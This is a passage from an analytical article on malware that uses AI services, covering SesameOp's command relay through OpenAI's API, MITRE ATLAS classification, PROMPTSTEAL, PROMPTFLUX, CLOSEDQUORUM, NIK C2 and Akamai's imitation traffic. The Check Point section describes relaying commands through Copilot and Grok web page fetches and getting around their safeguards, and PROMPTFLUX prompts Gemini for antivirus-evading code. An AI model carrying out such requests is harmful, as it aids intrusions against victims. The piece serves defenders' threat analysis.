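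SesameOp's novelty is therefore fairly narrow. It appears to be the first publicly documented real intrusion in which attackers used an AI company's API to carry commands and results. Microsoft does not explicitly claim a first, and Underhill more cautiously called it "one of the first known cases" of malware communicating through a legitimate AI service. Earlier cases may have gone undiscovered or unpublished.

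### How MITRE recorded the case

MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, added SesameOp to its ATLAS catalogue on 24 December 2025 as case AML.CS0042. It classes the case as an "incident" rather than an "exercise", its term for researchers' demonstrations.

The entry gives the target as "OpenAI Assistants API", which is odd because the intruders were spying on the organisation whose network they had entered. A reader who saw only that field might conclude that they had attacked OpenAI. PromptRiskDB's copy of the entry also contains a small inaccuracy. It says SesameOp deleted the assistants and messages it created, but according to Microsoft, it deleted only those that delivered commands.

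On the same day, MITRE added a technique called "AI Service API" (AML.T0096) to its catalogue. MITRE grades it "Realized", which ranks above "Feasible" and "Demonstrated". The entry's only reference is Microsoft's report, so the grade adds no independent evidence.

The definition fits SesameOp poorly. It begins, "Adversaries may communicate using the API of an AI service on the victim's system," where "on the victim's system" could describe the location of either the malware or the AI service. SesameOp qualifies only under the first reading, because the service ran on OpenAI's servers and Microsoft never says that the victim was an OpenAI customer.

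The rest of the definition favours the second reading. It refers to commands hidden in the AI service's normal traffic, and to attackers who reduce their footprint by using infrastructure already on the victim's system. SesameOp came with its own key and code for contacting OpenAI. It did use an existing Visual Studio utility and, in some configurations, the computer's proxy settings, but neither is an AI service.

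A security team that took the definition literally might check only the AI tools its own organisation uses and miss malware that carries its own API key. The *AI Service API* page in D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, repeats the definition and does not yet link the technique to any defence.

### Three ways for malware to use an AI service

Press coverage often grouped SesameOp with malware that works quite differently. Decipher's *Google* (2025), published two days after Microsoft's report, had a headline about attackers testing AI "during malware execution". The article discussed SesameOp together with two programs that query a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. All three programs contacted an AI company's servers, but for different purposes.

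| Use of the AI service | Malware | What the service supplied | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | SesameOp | Storage for commands and results | Used in a real intrusion |
| Source of commands or code | PROMPTSTEAL, also called LAMEHUG | Windows commands written by a model | Used against Ukraine |
| Source of commands or code | PROMPTFLUX | New versions of the malware's own code | In development in November 2025 |
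| Chooser of the next action | CLOSEDQUORUM | Models' votes on what to do | No confirmed deployment |

PROMPTSTEAL is the best-documented case of malware that gets its commands from a language model. MITRE ATLAS attributes it to APT28, a Russian state-backed hacking group, which used it against Ukraine's security and defence sector in mid-2025. The group emailed the malware from a compromised official account. The malware sent plain-language requests to the model Qwen 2.5 Coder through Hugging Face's API. The model returned commands for collecting system information and documents, and the malware ran them and sent the results to the group's servers. In the report quoted by Decipher, Google called this the first time it had seen malware query a language model in live operations.

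PROMPTFLUX sent prompts to Google's Gemini model requesting rewrites of the malware's code that antivirus software would not recognise. The malware could not yet compromise a device when Google described it, and Google disabled its associated assets.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a similar program, HONESTCUE. It sent Gemini the same request each time, for code that would download and start a second piece of malware. Google thinks one person or a small group was testing the idea, and that the request would probably not have looked malicious out of context. A safeguard that screens requests could therefore have read this one, unlike in the SesameOp case, but the text gave little reason to block it.

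**CLOSEDQUORUM** goes further by letting models choose what the malware does. Fetterman (2026) describes it in *The Closed Quorum* for Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group. The program can have up to four models, from DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google, vote on its next action from a limited set, and it carries out the action with the most votes. It is meant to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets without further orders from a person or a C2 server.

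That description comes from reading the program's code. The publicly distributed version contained placeholder API keys, so Fetterman did not see the whole system running. Talos has not confirmed that anyone has used the program against a victim, although traces in the file led to a developer who had posted on criminal forums about payment-card fraud.

One difference between these uses is whether the malware needed the provider's models. If the provider had switched them off but left everything else running, SesameOp would have worked as before. PROMPTSTEAL would have had no commands to run, and CLOSEDQUORUM could not have selected its next step.

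### Relays without an account

In February 2026, Check Point Research showed that an attacker could use an AI service as a relay without an account or API key. The team used the public websites of Microsoft's Copilot and xAI's Grok, which both worked without a login and could fetch web pages.

The principle is the same as in RatGPT. A test program opened the assistant in a hidden browser window and asked it to summarise a page on the researchers' website, which posed as a fan club for Siamese cats. The assistant's request for the page carried information about the computer to the site, and its summary brought back a command. In the test, the command opened the Windows calculator.

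This removes the weakness that ended SesameOp's channel, which relied on an API key and account that OpenAI could disable. But the attacker again needs a website, and the provider can stop its assistant from visiting it. The assistant also has to carry out the attacker's requests. Check Point found that Copilot and Grok had some safeguards against obviously suspicious requests, but its researchers could get around them.

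Check Point reported the findings to the security teams at Microsoft and xAI. The MITRE ATLAS entry for this demonstration doesn't include a vendor response, though several other entries do. It includes the researchers' advice that providers should require stronger authentication for features that fetch web pages and make their assistants' requests more visible to defenders.

MITRE classified the demonstration as an exercise and created a separate technique for it. According to MITRE D3FEND's *AI Service Web Interface*, defenders facing such a channel have to look less at keys and accounts and more at automated browsers, the text of prompts and the pages that assistants fetch. No published evidence shows criminals or spies using the method.

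### Malware that imitates AI traffic

Akamai, which delivers and protects web traffic, found malware that imitated an AI service without using one. The malware first tried to reach a fixed internet address. If that failed, it contacted a small program that the attackers ran on Tencent Cloud, a Chinese hosting service. The program's web address ended in "/v1/chat/completions", which OpenAI introduced for requests to its chat models and many other providers have adopted.

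The disguise was poor, because a genuine request of this kind names a model, includes the conversation and carries a key, while the malware sent only a string of encoded text. Akamai compared the malware's requests with traffic to 151 such addresses among its customers and found that the genuine requests all resembled one another but the malware's did not resemble them. An organisation that decrypts and inspects its traffic could spot the difference, but a log of web addresses alone might not reveal it.

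Akamai's conclusion overstates the finding by describing the malicious data as hidden in traffic "destined for legitimate LLM services". Its analysis shows that the data went to the attackers' own program, so no AI company could have closed this channel. Akamai acknowledges that it is speculating when it says the attackers chose the address to make the traffic look legitimate to network administrators. The explanation is plausible because the address's ending does nothing else for the malware.

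### NIK C2

In *NIK C2*, an October 2026 report for Cisco Talos, Raghuprasad (2026) described a set of tools for controlling infected Windows computers. Unlike SesameOp, NIK C2 sends its orders through the attackers' own servers, with several fallback addresses. It uses OpenAI's API to analyse stolen data. An operator types a request, the malware sends it to OpenAI from the victim's computer, and the answer returns to the operator through the attackers' servers.

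NIK C2 is almost the reverse of SesameOp, which used OpenAI to relay commands without using a model. It also differs slightly from PROMPTSTEAL, because the model's answer goes to a person, who decides what to do with it.

Talos found at least three versions and an active server, and concluded with moderate confidence that the tools were fully functional. Mascellino notes that when the malware falls back on a victim's OpenAI key, the victim pays for the analysis of its own stolen data.

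The key makes NIK C2, like SesameOp, hard to classify under MITRE's definition of "AI Service API". NIK C2 can use AI access that already exists on the victim's system, as the definition seems to require, but its commands do not travel through the AI service. SesameOp's commands did, but it used the intruders' own access.

### An old technique or an early sign?

One reading of SesameOp is that intruders applied an old technique to a new service. Its resemblance to Crutch supports this, as does the fact that it used no AI model. Almost any service that stored text and had an API would have worked as a command channel.

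Recorded Future's *AI Malware*, a sceptical review of cases up to November 2025, lends some support to this view. It defines AI malware as software whose development or behaviour depends on generative AI. The review leaves out SesameOp, whose behaviour does not meet that definition. It grades other cases from level 1 (experiments) to level 5 (campaigns that run without human oversight). PROMPTFLUX is at level 1 and PROMPTSTEAL at level 3. No case reached level 5, and only one reached level 4, an espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude. Critics disputed how much of that campaign the AI had carried out.

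The other reading is that AI services are becoming tools that attackers rely on. Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote in February 2026 that it had seen no "breakthrough capabilities" among government-backed attackers, but it called the experimental malware an early indicator and expected more. That report and Recorded Future's review predate Talos's publications on CLOSEDQUORUM and NIK C2. NIK C2 is stronger evidence for this reading than most of the earlier examples, because Talos found working infrastructure.

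Security companies have a commercial interest in this question. Akamai uses part of its article to describe the protection its products offer, and Recorded Future invites its readers to see how its service tracks AI malware. Google sells security services and also runs Gemini, so it has reasons both to report threats and to reassure people about its own model. Recorded Future counts four announcements of a "first-ever" kind of AI malware or attack between July and November 2025. One concerned the ransomware PromptLock, which turned out to be part of an academic project. The commercial interests and the repeated "first-ever" claims are reasons to trust the analysis of a sample more than the claims about what it means for the future. They don't make the technical findings false, and Akamai published digital fingerprints of its files so that others could check them.

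The later cases only partly support the second reading. In PROMPTSTEAL and NIK C2, attackers used AI models during real operations or from live servers, but neither relayed commands through an AI company. Check Point's relay was a demonstration, and the malware Akamai described only faked contact with an AI service. Of these cases, only SesameOp used an AI provider to relay commands in a known intrusion.

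The malware Akamai reported may be the best evidence that SesameOp's choice of host was more than a curiosity. It only imitated AI traffic, so its developers gained no storage, model or trusted address. They apparently thought the resemblance was useful in itself, which makes sense only if AI traffic has become common enough for defenders to overlook.
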